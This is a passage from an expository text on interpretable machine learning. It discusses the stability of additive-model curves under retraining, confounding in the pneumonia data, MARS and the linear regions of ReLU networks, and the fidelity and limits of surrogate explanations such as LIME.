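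(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + 0.01 × (w₁ − w₂)²

and the analyst accepts an excess of up to 0.01. The sum of the weights must then stay between 0.9 and 1.1, but their difference can be anything from −1 to 1. Weights of 1 and 0 are acceptable, as are 0 and 1 or 0.5 and 0.5. Weights of 3 and −2 are not, because their excess is 0.25. The data determine the combined effect quite precisely but say little about how to divide it.

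Some conclusions hold for every model in the set. In data on diabetes, Zhong and colleagues calculated the smallest and largest importance that each input has in any good model. Blood glucose ranked far above the other inputs on both measures, so a doctor can rely on its importance without choosing a model. The method also shows how far an expert can edit a curve. The risk of diabetes fell with blood pressure except for a jump at about 60, and in 0.04 seconds the software found a good model without the jump. Two other edits, which moved the steps next to the jump to particular heights, produced models outside the set. The closest good models still had a small jump.

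Zhang and colleagues also favour giving experts several models to compare. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), people can easily explore even hundreds of millions of models if software organizes them well. Zhong and colleagues are more cautious. They leave open how a person could make sense of the many positions the steps can take, each with its own ellipsoid.

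### How curves change when an insurer retrains

Insurers retrain their pricing models regularly, so an actuary who has explained a curve to a regulator may have to explain a different one a year later. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, measured how much the curves change. They used three public car-insurance datasets of 100,021 to 183,999 policyholders each, and modelled how often customers claim, how much a claim costs, and the total cost per year.

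Their measure compares the old and new heights of every term at each policyholder's values:

MSS = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ [fₜ,new(xᵢ) − fₜ,old(xᵢ)]²

Here i indexes the N policyholders, and t indexes all the curves and pairwise interactions. The square root, RMSS, is on the same scale as the contributions, which here is the logarithm of the prediction. If retraining raises one customer's contribution for vehicle age by 0.1 and lowers the contribution for driver's age by 0.1, the customer's prediction stays the same, but the sum of squared changes is 0.02. Côté and Côté therefore also recorded the average percentage change in the predictions.

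To imitate an update, they trained each model on part of the data, then retrained it after adding another random sample. Both samples came from the same population, so the experiment shows the effect of more data but not of changes in driving, prices or customers over time. The table shows the results for claim frequency on beMTPL97, a dataset with 163,212 policyholders and 11 inputs. XGBoost, a boosted-tree model with more complex interactions, has no separate curves to compare.

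| Model | Change in curves (RMSS) | Average change in prediction | Prediction error (deviance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear model | 0.021 | 1.7% | 0.5371 |
| GAM with splines | 0.159 | 3.2% | 0.5368 |
| EBM | 0.108 | 6.1% | 0.5346 |
| XGBoost | – | 7.5% | 0.5327 |

The linear model had the most stable curves for all three outcomes on beMTPL97, followed by the EBM and then the spline GAM. Averaged over the three outcomes, the EBM and XGBoost tied as the most accurate models, and the linear model was the least accurate. The EBM was more stable than the linear model on the smallest set of inputs, four categorical variables, where its terms changed less.

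The spline GAM's curves changed more than the EBM's, yet its predictions changed only about half as much. Côté and Côté explain that changes in different curves can offset each other, as concurvity would lead one to expect. The measure of curve change, RMSS, probably contributes too, because it squares the changes, so a few policyholders with extreme values can dominate it while hardly affecting the average change in predictions. Côté and Côté found such policyholders in the spline GAM. In another dataset, its RMSS for claim frequency was 4.17, although its predictions changed by only 5.3 percent on average. A change of 4.17 in a single term, with nothing to offset it, would multiply or divide a prediction by about 64.

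Most of the instability came from ranges with little data. On beMTPL97, the spline GAM's curve for vehicle age contributed by far the most to its total instability, and the old and new versions differed mainly for very old vehicles. The EBM's curves for vehicle age, policyholder's age and latitude also changed most where there were few policyholders. These ranges count for little in an average over policyholders, so the changes there must have been large. Plotting the number of cases under each part of the curve would warn readers about this. Retraining the EBM also sometimes selected different interactions, which added to its instability.

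An insurer can reduce these changes by anchoring, which means starting the new model from the old model's predictions and fitting only what they leave unexplained. Anchoring cut the change in the EBM's curves by about half or more in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and outcome. For claim frequency on beMTPL97, RMSS fell from 0.108 to 0.052 and the average change in prediction fell from 6.1 to 2.4 percent, while the prediction error rose by only 0.1 percent.

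Anchoring increased the error more for the other two outcomes on that dataset, by 0.8 percent for the size of claims and 2.2 percent for total cost. In both cases the anchored EBM predicted worse than the ordinary linear model. A milder remedy, keeping the old tuning settings when retraining, usually made the curves more stable with little loss of accuracy. Because anchoring starts the new curve from the old one, their similarity is partly built in, so it provides less evidence that the new data support the old shape.

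### What a stable curve says about the world

If a curve stays the same under ordinary retraining, random variation in the sample probably has little effect on it. The curve can still be wrong, and more data of the same kind may not correct it. The linear model for car insurance was stable partly because a straight line cannot bend to fit a handful of very old vehicles. If the true effect is curved, the line will be wrong in much the same way each time the model is retrained.

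The pneumonia model is a more serious example. Caruana's 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, traced the problem to a mid-1990s study to decide which patients could safely stay at home. About 11 percent of the 14,199 patients in the data died. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a program that learned readable rules found that asthma lowered the risk of death. The researchers suspected that the network had learned the same pattern, so they used logistic regression instead. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues published in 2015 showed the asthma effect again and also gave a lower risk to patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease.

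The explanation had to come from medical knowledge. Besides receiving more aggressive treatment, often in intensive care, patients with asthma tended to seek help sooner. An invented example shows how treatment alone can reverse the apparent effect:

| | Risk of death with intensive care | Risk with ordinary care | Share in intensive care | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 4% | 20% | 90% | 5.6% |
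| No asthma | 2% | 10% | 10% | 9.2% |

Asthma doubles the risk under either kind of care, yet patients with asthma die less often overall. A model that omits the type of care will correctly learn that asthma is associated with lower risk. Training on a million more patients from the same hospitals would make the estimate more stable without changing its direction. Correcting it would require outcomes for asthma patients who did not receive special care, and Caruana notes that collecting those data would be unethical.

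Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on how the model is used. Caruana considers the model suitable for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under the usual treatment. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that treatment, so it would have to correct the asthma term first. Caruana advises against simply removing inputs like asthma, because related inputs could then absorb part of the effect, where a doctor would be less likely to notice it.

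In the intensive-care data, the EBM's curve showed a sudden drop in risk at an oxygen measurement of 332. Explaining the drop also required outside knowledge, because the curve could not show that 332 was the average measurement, filled in for patients without a test.

Zhong and colleagues found a dip at about 330 for the same input in their set of good models. Of the 10,000 models they sampled, 7,012 had a downward jump there, but some of the others had an upward one. The 70 percent depends on how they defined and sampled the set, so it is not the probability that the dip is real. They attribute the disagreement to a bin that held only 0.012 percent of the patients, or about three people in a dataset the size of Chang and colleagues'. A value filled in for everyone who skipped the test should be far more common than that. The two studies may therefore have found different steps that are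 close together, and a reader who knew about the filled-in values could easily misattribute the second step to them.

In the real intensive-care data, the EBM's curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these round numbers, which would lower their risk. This is plausible, but at least part of the pattern could come from the fitting method, because the tree-based methods' curves also dropped at 175 and jumped at 225 in the simulation with a smooth true curve. The curve alone can't show which explanation is right, but treatment records could help.

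A curve in an additive model does not by itself show the effect of changing an input. The difference between two points on the curve compares cases that differ in that input and match on the other recorded inputs. It equals the effect of changing the input only if the cases also match on every unrecorded factor that affects the outcome. In the pneumonia data they do not, because patients received different types of care, which the data did not record.

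To estimate an input's total effect, an analyst must also leave out any inputs that are consequences of it. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the outcome depended on x₅, which was calculated from x₃. Changing x₃ would therefore change the outcome, although the more accurate model has no curve for x₃. To estimate the total effect of x₃, the analyst has to leave out x₅, which requires already knowing that x₅ depends on x₃ and not the reverse.

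## Models built from linear pieces

A GAM's curves can take almost any shape, so a reader usually has to read each one from a plot. A curve made of straight segments is easier to describe, because a short list of knots and slopes specifies it completely. Its usual building block is the hinge function, max(0, x − t), which is zero up to the knot t and then rises by one for each unit of x.

Suppose the invented lender's model adds this amount to the log-odds of default for a debt ratio of x percent:

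f(x) = 0.06 × max(0, x − 20) − 0.04 × max(0, x − 50)

Below 20 percent both hinges are zero, so debt adds nothing. Between 20 and 50 percent only the first hinge is active, and each percentage point adds 0.06. Above 50 percent both are active, and each point adds 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. A hinge's coefficient is therefore a change in slope. The risk keeps rising above 50 percent, but a reader who took −0.04 for the slope would conclude that more debt lowers it there.

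### Multivariate adaptive regression splines

The statistician Jerome Friedman published multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) in 1991. The method chooses the inputs and knots automatically. Räz describes two stages, building and pruning. Building starts with a constant, and each step adds a mirrored pair of hinges, max(0, x − t) and max(0, t − x), which allows a different slope on each side of the knot t. The software tries every input as x and every value of that input in the data as t, and it can also multiply the pair by a term already in the model. It keeps the pair that reduces the error most, and stops when the model has a preset number of terms.

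By then the model usually follows random variation in the data. Pruning removes one term at a time, always the one whose removal raises the error least. This produces a sequence of smaller models, and the software chooses among them by generalized cross-validation, a score that weighs error against complexity.

For house prices in thousands of dollars, with floor area in square metres and distance to the centre in kilometres, the result might be

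price = 310 + 0.9 × max(0, area − 100) − 1.2 × max(0, 100 − area) − 8 × max(0, distance − 3) + 0.1 × max(0, area − 100) × max(0, 6 − distance)

To make such a list readable, Friedman regrouped the terms by the inputs they use. The two terms that use only floor area add up to a curve that rises by 1.2 per square metre up to 100 square metres and by 0.9 after that. The distance curve is flat for 3 kilometres and then falls by 8 per kilometre. The last term is a pairwise interaction, which a reader can plot as a surface. Räz considers this regrouping the main source of MARS's interpretability because it shows which inputs act alone and which act together.

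Regrouping does not purify the terms, however, because the interaction still contains part of the effect of floor area. It raises the price of every large house within 6 kilometres of the centre, so the slope of 0.9 applies only to houses at least 6 kilometres out. At 2 kilometres, each extra square metre above 100 adds 0.9 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 to the price.

The interaction also means that this model is not piecewise linear. Where both of its hinges are active, their product is

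(area − 100) × (6 − distance) = 6 × area + 100 × distance − area × distance − 600

and the term area × distance makes the surface curved. If only one input changes, the price still follows straight segments, because MARS never uses an input twice in the same term, but the slopes depend on the other inputs. A MARS model is piecewise linear in all its inputs together only if the analyst forbids products, which turns it into a GAM with segmented curves. Hall and colleagues class MARS functions in general as linear but able to change direction, which is accurate only for this additive version. They leave MARS out of their main ranking because they consider it less accurate than fully nonlinear models and less interpretable than models that move in one direction.

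### Two kinds of simplicity

Linear models are simple when they have few terms, and decision trees are simple when they make few splits. MARS needs both kinds of simplicity, since each knot splits the range of an input. Generalized cross-validation combines them in a single measure:

complexity = number of terms + c × number of knots

The constant c sets how many terms each knot counts as. If c is 1, a model with seven terms and three knots has a complexity of 10, and one with five terms and four knots has a complexity of 9. If c is 3, their complexities are 16 and 17, so the second model becomes the more complex one.

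According to Räz, there is "no theoretical justification" for choosing one balance over another, so analysts choose pragmatically, for example by comparing accuracy. This choice partly determines which inputs stay in the model. If a MARS model omits the building's age, a reader therefore can't be sure that the data justified leaving it out, because a different penalty for knots might have kept it.

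### Trees, gates and the cost of having regions

A linear model tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions, like an ordinary decision tree, but has a linear formula at each end point instead of a single value. A gated linear model uses a separate function, the gate, to select one of several linear formulas for each case. Some gates instead blend the formulas in proportions that vary from case to case, so the result is not piecewise linear.

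Sums of hinges are continuous at the knots, but trees and gates can produce jumps. Suppose a lender calculates the log-odds of default as −1.5 + 0.05 × (debt ratio) for people who have been customers for less than 24 months, and as −2 + 0.03 × (debt ratio) for everyone else. At a debt ratio of 30, the predicted chance of default is 50 percent for a customer of 23 months and 25 percent for a customer of 24 months. A reader has to compare the two formulas to see this drop.

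In a single linear model, a reader who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. This is no longer true when the model has regions with different formulas. The reader then has to understand how the model divides the cases, as with a decision tree, as well as the formulas. A loan officer who has studied the formula for newer customers still has to learn the other formula and where the boundary lies. This is easy with two groups divided by one question, but much harder when the boundaries depend on many inputs at once.

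### Neural networks with ReLU units

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. It is therefore a hinge function of a weighted sum instead of a single input. A small network with two inputs and two units might be

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

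Once it is clear which units are active, the rest is ordinary algebra:

| First unit | Second unit | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | −5 + x₁ + 3x₂ |
| Active | Inactive | −5 + 2x₁ + 2x₂ |
| Inactive | Active | 1 − x₁ + x₂ |
| Inactive | Inactive | 1 |

The network is exactly piecewise linear, with four linear regions. Raising x₁ by 1 can change the output by −1, 0, 1 or 2, depending on the region.

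With two inputs, the boundary between a unit's active and inactive sides is a straight line. Two lines can divide the plane into four regions, but a third line can cross only three of those, so three lines make at most seven. For one layer of n units and d inputs, the maximum is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. With 20 units and 5 inputs this gives

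1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504 = 21,700

Gaines and Bi (2026) point out in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that a one-layer network has this number of regions unless its weights are degenerate, for example because two boundaries are exactly parallel.

This network has only 141 adjustable numbers, so its 21,700 formulas are closely related. Crossing a given unit's boundary always changes the coefficients by the same amounts, so a list of the 20 hinges describes the network far more briefly than a list of the regions. But every hinge mixes all five inputs, so Huber and colleagues' objection to adding unlike quantities applies to the boundaries as well as the formulas. A bank would have to explain both why a formula adds debt to late payments and why another such sum determines which formula to use.

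In deeper networks, the boundaries of later units bend wherever they cross those of earlier ones, and the number of regions grows quickly. Gaines and Bi trained small networks on points from three clusters and counted every region. These are the averages for networks with five inputs and 16 units per layer:

| Layers | Linear regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 1.78 million |
| 4 | 5.03 million |

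The largest of these networks has 64 units. Gaines and Bi searched a 128-unit network that predicted Californian house prices from eight inputs, but stopped after 8 million regions.

An exact account of one decision may still be manageable when an account of the whole network is not, because a single region can have a fairly short description. Gaines and Bi prove that regions have, on average, at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, however large the network. With five inputs, a typical region has about ten boundaries or fewer. Its formula and each of its boundaries take six numbers, so a region with ten boundaries takes 66 numbers to describe. In their tests on real data, the regions that contained training cases tended to have more neighbours than this limit on the average.

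### Extracting the exact formulas

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, turned this into a method called OpenBox. It runs a case through the network and records which units are active. With two hidden layers, the coefficients for that case are

w = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the layers' weight matrices. D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one, so they delete the inactive units from the calculation. The resulting formula reproduces the network's output exactly, before any link function, for every case in the same region. OpenBox does this for all the training cases and so skips regions that contain none.

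Chu and colleagues call a model interpretable if it explicitly provides the features that define its decisions. By that definition, every ReLU network becomes interpretable once OpenBox has listed its formulas. But their own experiments show that the definition is too weak. They trained networks with ten hidden units on 8,000 pictures of clothing, each with 784 pixels. The network that distinguished coats from pullovers used 23 formulas, and the one that distinguished ankle boots from bags used 78. Each formula has a weight for every pixel, and Chu and colleagues displayed these weights as an image. They concede that the coat network's accuracy came with "cluttered decision features that may be hard to understand".

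Training the networks with non-negative weights, many of them close to zero, produced clearer images. The number of formulas fell from 78 to 3 for boots and bags and from 23 to 18 for coats and pullovers, with almost no loss of accuracy on new pictures. In the constrained network for coats and pullovers, one formula covered more than 98 percent of the training pictures. This network was easier to read largely because it had become almost a single linear model with few important weights.

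In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) extracted formulas in the same way and then tried to reduce their number. They grouped neighbouring regions with similar coefficients, merged very small groups into larger ones, and fitted a new linear or logistic regression to the data in each group. The table gives the number of formulas one network used for its training cases, which made up 80 percent of the data. The last two columns are averages over 100 repetitions.

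| Data | Cases | Inputs | Formulas in use | Formulas after merging | Test result before and after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wave | 2,000 | 1 | 64 | 10.3 | Squared error 0.049, 0.072 |
| Simulated circles | 2,000 | 2 | 530 | 9.4 | AUC 0.917, 0.872 |
| Boston house prices | 506 | 13 | 155 | 4.0 | Squared error 0.0074, 0.0079 |
| FICO credit data | 9,871 | 35 | 7,423 | 1.6 | AUC 0.800, 0.805 |

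On the credit data, the network used almost as many formulas as it had training cases. Of its regions, 98.2 percent contained only one case or only cases with the same outcome. The formula for such a region describes exactly what the network computes there, but one borrower's record isn't enough to tell whether the formula's 35 coefficients reflect anything about borrowers in general. Sudjianto and colleagues call such formulas questionable and recommend interpreting only regions with enough cases.

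Merging gives up exactness, because the new regressions are a different model from the network. It reduced accuracy on the simulated wave and circles data, where the true pattern is strongly curved. On the credit data, one or two logistic regressions predicted slightly better than the network with its thousands of formulas. Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that a deep network is unnecessarily complicated for these data, so in this case the analysis produced a readable model that can replace the network.

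They also applied the method to home loans, using a network with 55 inputs and ten hidden units. Merging the network's 62 regions into three groups raised the test AUC from 0.832 to 0.839. In the largest group, which had 85 percent of the loans, the most important inputs were credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. In a group where 90 percent of borrowers defaulted, the most important input was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. A credit officer could make sense of these results, but the original network still assigned each borrower to a group, through a lookup table that matched its 62 regions to the three groups. Anyone who wanted to know why a borrower belonged to the high-risk group had to go back to the network's own boundaries. Sudjianto and colleagues also built a network with three hidden units that predicts about as well and doesn't need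 the lookup table, though each of its predictions can combine several hinges.

### What a count of regions reveals

Researchers count different things when they measure how many regions trained networks use. OpenBox counts regions that contain training cases, while Gaines and Bi tried to count all regions. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, counted the regions on a flat slice through the space of possible images that passes through three images from different classes. A classifier of handwritten digits had 12,817 regions on its slice, and a classifier of clothing had 78,178. Networks that learned from images without labels had fewer, between 3,653 and 8,731 for digits, but were less accurate. Even the lowest figure is far more formulas than anyone could compare by eye, and it covers only a two-dimensional slice.

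A network with few linear regions can also be a poor model. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, trained networks with three layers of 32 units on points in a square with random labels, which a network can only memorize. Before training, the networks had about 1,150 regions in the square. After long training, networks given 500 points had 4,229 regions, while those given 10,000 points had only 41. The networks with 41 regions had the shortest list of formulas, but they failed to form a useful boundary between the classes.

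Qi and colleagues also studied straight lines through the regions. A case follows such a line when one input changes and the others stay fixed. They proved that a network with three layers of 64 units has at most 65³ = 274,625 linear pieces along any such line, though trained networks had far fewer. Still, each case has its own chain of segments, whereas in a GAM without interactions one curve describes an input's effect for every case.

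That difference matters more to a reader than the number of regions. An additive MARS model with ten inputs and two knots per input has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 regions, nearly three times as many as the network with 20 units. Because the inputs contribute separately, a reader can ignore the regions and look at ten curves of three segments each. The 64 formulas for the simulated wave also form a single curve that fits on one plot, because there is only one input. A reader needs a short description of how the pieces fit together, such as separate curves or a small tree. Piecewise linearity does not guarantee one, since networks with millions of regions are also piecewise linear.

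## Linear pieces as a stand-in for another model

A company may want to keep a model it cannot read, for example because no simpler model predicts as well. An analyst can then fit a second, simpler model to the first one's outputs and read that instead. The second model is called a surrogate, and its fidelity is how closely it reproduces the original's outputs. OpenBox extracts exact formulas from a neural network, but there may be thousands of them. A surrogate made of linear pieces has far fewer formulas, but it only approximates the network's outputs.

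### Building a surrogate

The analyst first chooses a set of inputs, which can be real cases or invented ones, then runs the original model on each and records the output. The real outcomes play no part. If the model gave a borrower a 60 percent chance of default, the surrogate should also give 60 percent, even if the borrower repaid. The analyst next divides the possible inputs into regions and fits a linear formula to the outputs in each. The last step is to measure fidelity on inputs that were not part of the fitting, often with

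R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

where f is the original model, g is the surrogate and f̄ is the original's average output. A score of 1 means that the two models always agree. A score of 0 means that the surrogate does no better than giving every case the average.

Suppose the original model computes x² for a single input between 0 and 1. An analyst who doesn't know this queries it at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and joins the results with straight lines:

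| Range of x | Surrogate's formula | Surrogate's slope | True slope across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2x | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6x − 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.0x − 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.4x − 0.48 | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1.8x − 0.80 | 1.8 | 1.6 to 2.0 |

The surrogate is furthest from the curve in the middle of each piece, where it is 0.01 too high. At 0.5, for example, it gives 0.26 instead of 0.25. If the cases are spread evenly, its R² is 0.9994, which almost anyone would consider excellent.

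The slopes are much less accurate. Each one is correct at the midpoint of its piece and wrong by 0.2 at the ends. Raising x from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01 to the original's output but 0.02 to the surrogate's, so a reader would think the effect is twice its true size. This matters because people want a surrogate's slopes, to learn how the original responds to each input. They seldom need its outputs, which they can get from the original.

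The surrogate's slope also jumps at each knot. At inputs of 0.399 and 0.401, the original model's slopes are 0.798 and 0.802, while the surrogate's are 0.6 and 1.0. If these were two loan applicants, a bank that used the surrogate to explain its decisions would report an effect two thirds larger to the second applicant than to the first, although its model treats them almost identically.

Adding pieces reduces the error in both the output and the slope, but the slope error shrinks more slowly. With n equal pieces, the largest error is 1/(4n²) in the output and 1/n in the slope. For fifty pieces, these are 0.0001 and 0.02.

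Close agreement in output puts no limit on the error in a surrogate's slopes unless the analyst also knows how sharply the original model's curve can bend. Suppose the original computes x + 0.01 × sin(100x), a straight line with a tiny ripple. The surrogate g(x) = x is never wrong by more than 0.01, but the original's slope varies between 0 and 2 while the surrogate's is always 1.

With several inputs, the number of pieces also becomes a problem. Five pieces on each of six inputs make a grid of 5⁶ = 15,625 regions. Each region's formula has six coefficients and a constant, so the surrogate contains 109,375 numbers. A dataset of 10,000 real cases would leave at least 5,625 regions empty, and the analyst would have to fill them with invented cases.

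### Letting a tree choose the regions

A decision tree can put the boundaries between linear pieces only where they improve the fit. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, compared four ways of growing such a tree. The simplest, called SLIM, starts with one linear formula for all cases. It then tries every input and every cut point, fits a separate formula on each side, and keeps the split that reduces the error most. It repeats this on each side until the best split improves the fit by less than a chosen percentage.

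In one of their simulations, three inputs varied between −1 and 1 and the outcome was x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃ plus a little noise. Herbinger and colleagues trained boosted trees on these data and then fitted SLIM to the boosted trees' predictions, 100 times for each stopping rule:

| Smallest improvement that justifies a split | Average number of regions | Fewest and most regions | R² on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
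| 15% | 2.3 | 2 and 6 | 0.963 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2 and 14 | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.3 | 8 and 17 | 0.991 |

The surrogate with about two regions already has high fidelity, but its slopes can be badly wrong. In the true formula, the slope of x₂ is 4 + 3x₃, which runs from 1 to 7. If the tree splits at x₃ = 0, the best formulas for the two sides are x₁ + 2.5x₂ and x₁ + 5.5x₂. If it splits at x₂ = 0, they are x₁ + 4x₂ − 1.5x₃ and x₁ + 4x₂ + 1.5x₃. Both surrogates have an R² of 0.9625 against the true formula, so there is no reason to prefer either on fidelity.

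A reader of the first surrogate would conclude that x₃ matters only because it changes the effect of x₂, and a reader of the second that x₂ has the same effect on everyone. When x₃ is close to 1, the true slope of x₂ is almost 7, but the surrogates give 5.5 and 4.

Trees did better when the original model treated distinct groups differently. In another simulation, four linear formulas described the outcome exactly, and SLIM and a method called GUIDE needed only a few regions to reproduce it. The other two methods tended to split on the wrong input and ended up with more regions and lower fidelity. For smooth interactions like x₂x₃, Herbinger and colleagues suggest at least considering a GAM with pairwise terms, because a tree needs many splits to approximate a gradual change.

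### LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

Someone who wants to understand a single decision needs only the piece around that case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME to produce it. LIME needs no access to the inside of the original model. It first generates variations of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or hiding patches of a picture, and runs the original model on each. It then gives every variation z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the case:

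weight(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Finally, it fits a linear formula with a limited number of inputs, giving the most weight to errors on heavily weighted variations. The bandwidth σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. If σ is 0.75, a variation at a distance of 0.75 has a weight of 0.37 and one at a distance of 1.5 has a weight of 0.02.

The size of the neighbourhood can determine the sign of a coefficient. Suppose the original model computes x³ − 0.3x and the case of interest is at x = 0. As x increases, the output falls near zero but rises further out. The best straight line for x between −0.2 and 0.2 has a slope of −0.28 and an R² above 0.99. For x between −1 and 1, the best line has a slope of +0.30 and an R² of 0.57. Each slope is correct for its own range, so an explanation that leaves out the range is incomplete.

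In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) found the same reversal with a small neural network that separated two crescent-shaped groups of points. They sampled points inside a circle around one case and fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs. The coefficient of the first input was positive with the largest circle but negative with smaller ones, where fidelity was higher.

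Poyiadzi and colleagues describe the choice of radius as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage, where coverage is the size of the region that the surrogate describes. Shrinking the region lets a simple formula fit well, but the user then learns little from the formula about cases outside that region. If two surrogates are equally simple and equally faithful, the one with more coverage is better. They recommend showing the user how the coefficients change over a range of radii instead of looking for one correct radius. They also fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh sample of 200 points, to show how much of the variation came from sampling.

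LIME can also fail when the neighbourhood is very small, where a linear formula ought to fit best. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, used LIME to explain a random forest that classified wines. The version of LIME for tables sets the bandwidth, σ, to 0.75 without a stated reason. Raising σ to 100 changed the ranking of the inputs, and lowering it to 0.1 made every coefficient zero. LIME generates its variations before it applies the weights, so with a small σ nearly all the weight fell on the original wine, leaving almost nothing to fit. For the two wines they examined in detail, the formula accounted for at most 60 percent of the variation in the forest's outputs at any bandwidth.

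Gaudel and colleagues propose generating the variations at the chosen distance from the start. If the original model is smooth, the coefficients then approach its true slopes as the neighbourhood shrinks. A random forest is not smooth. Its output stays constant until an input crosses a cut point and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, which is correct but useless as an explanation. An analyst explaining such a model has to decide what size of input change matters to the user.

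Images raise a further difficulty, because LIME has to fill the patches it hides with something. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, studied a photograph that a neural network classified as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83 percent. When they hid all but one patch by filling each of the others with its own average colour, the probability was still 77 percent. When they used black, it dropped to 9 percent. The choice of colour also reversed the order of the two most important patches in LIME's explanation. Fixing the random seed for the sampling makes LIME return the same answer every time, but Sokol and Flach consider this stability an illusion.

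### Agreement with the model and accuracy about outcomes

A surrogate with high fidelity can still be a poor guide to the original model's training data. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) compares three models on each of several datasets: a neural network, a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs, and an ordinary linear regression fitted to the real outcomes. The first column shows how well the surrogate reproduced the network, and the others show how well each model predicted the outcomes.

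| Data | Fidelity of surrogate (R²) | Linear regression (R²) | Network (R²) | Surrogate (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wave, x × sin(x) | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The wave is a check that the fidelity score works, since no straight line can fit it. On the insurance data, the surrogate reproduced 92 percent of the variation in the network's outputs but missed everything that made the network better than a linear regression. This is possible because the network explained just 9 percentage points more of the variation in costs than the regression did, and the 8 percent of the variation in its outputs that the surrogate missed is large enough to include that whole advantage.

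The surrogate did worse than the linear regression even though both are linear, so limited flexibility doesn't explain the difference. If a network has learned the average cost for every kind of customer, the straight line that best fits its outputs is also the one that best fits the costs, apart from random variation. The drop from 0.78 to 0.67 therefore suggests that this network made systematic errors and that the surrogate copied them. Copying errors would be a fault in a model for predicting costs, but an explanation of the network should include those errors.

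Eshbaugh also trained a network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80 percent of the income range, and tested it on the areas left out:

| Income range | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was nearly the same in the middle and at the top, but the surrogate predicted much worse than the network in the middle and better at the top. A fidelity score measures only the distance between two models. In Räz's terms, it is evidence about understanding the network. Learning about house prices requires comparing the predictions with real prices.

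### The dispute over approximate explanations

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to any use of surrogates as explanations. Such explanations "must be wrong", because a surrogate that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary. If a surrogate agrees with its model 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Rudin argues that a user who doesn't know whether an explanation is correct cannot trust the explanation or the model.

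Anyone who has both models can detect some of these errors by running them on the case in question and comparing the outputs. A surrogate that gives the right output for the wrong reason is much harder to detect, and Rudin considers this the more important problem. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Since age and criminal history are correlated with race, a surrogate that uses race could reproduce the scores well without showing how COMPAS calculates them.

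An analyst could test this by changing only the defendant's race in the input and running COMPAS again, but that requires access to the program, which is proprietary. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions". That would be accurate for ProPublica's model, which described how the scores varied with race.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, disputes the inference that a model is misleading because it is wrong. She points out that scientists often use models they know to be false. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles do not interact. At low pressure and high temperature, this hardly affects the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, and physicists know to use another law at high pressure. Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed that nitrogen from roads travels only five kilometres. The assumption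 saved computing time but shifted blame from roads to farms, and the institute later removed it.

The same test applies to the surrogate for x². It is a good simplification for someone who wants the output to within 0.01, but not for someone who wants to know how much a small increase in x matters near zero, because it distorts that effect. Leading methods for scoring the importance of inputs, the family to which LIME belongs, also often fail as idealizations under Sullivan's framework.

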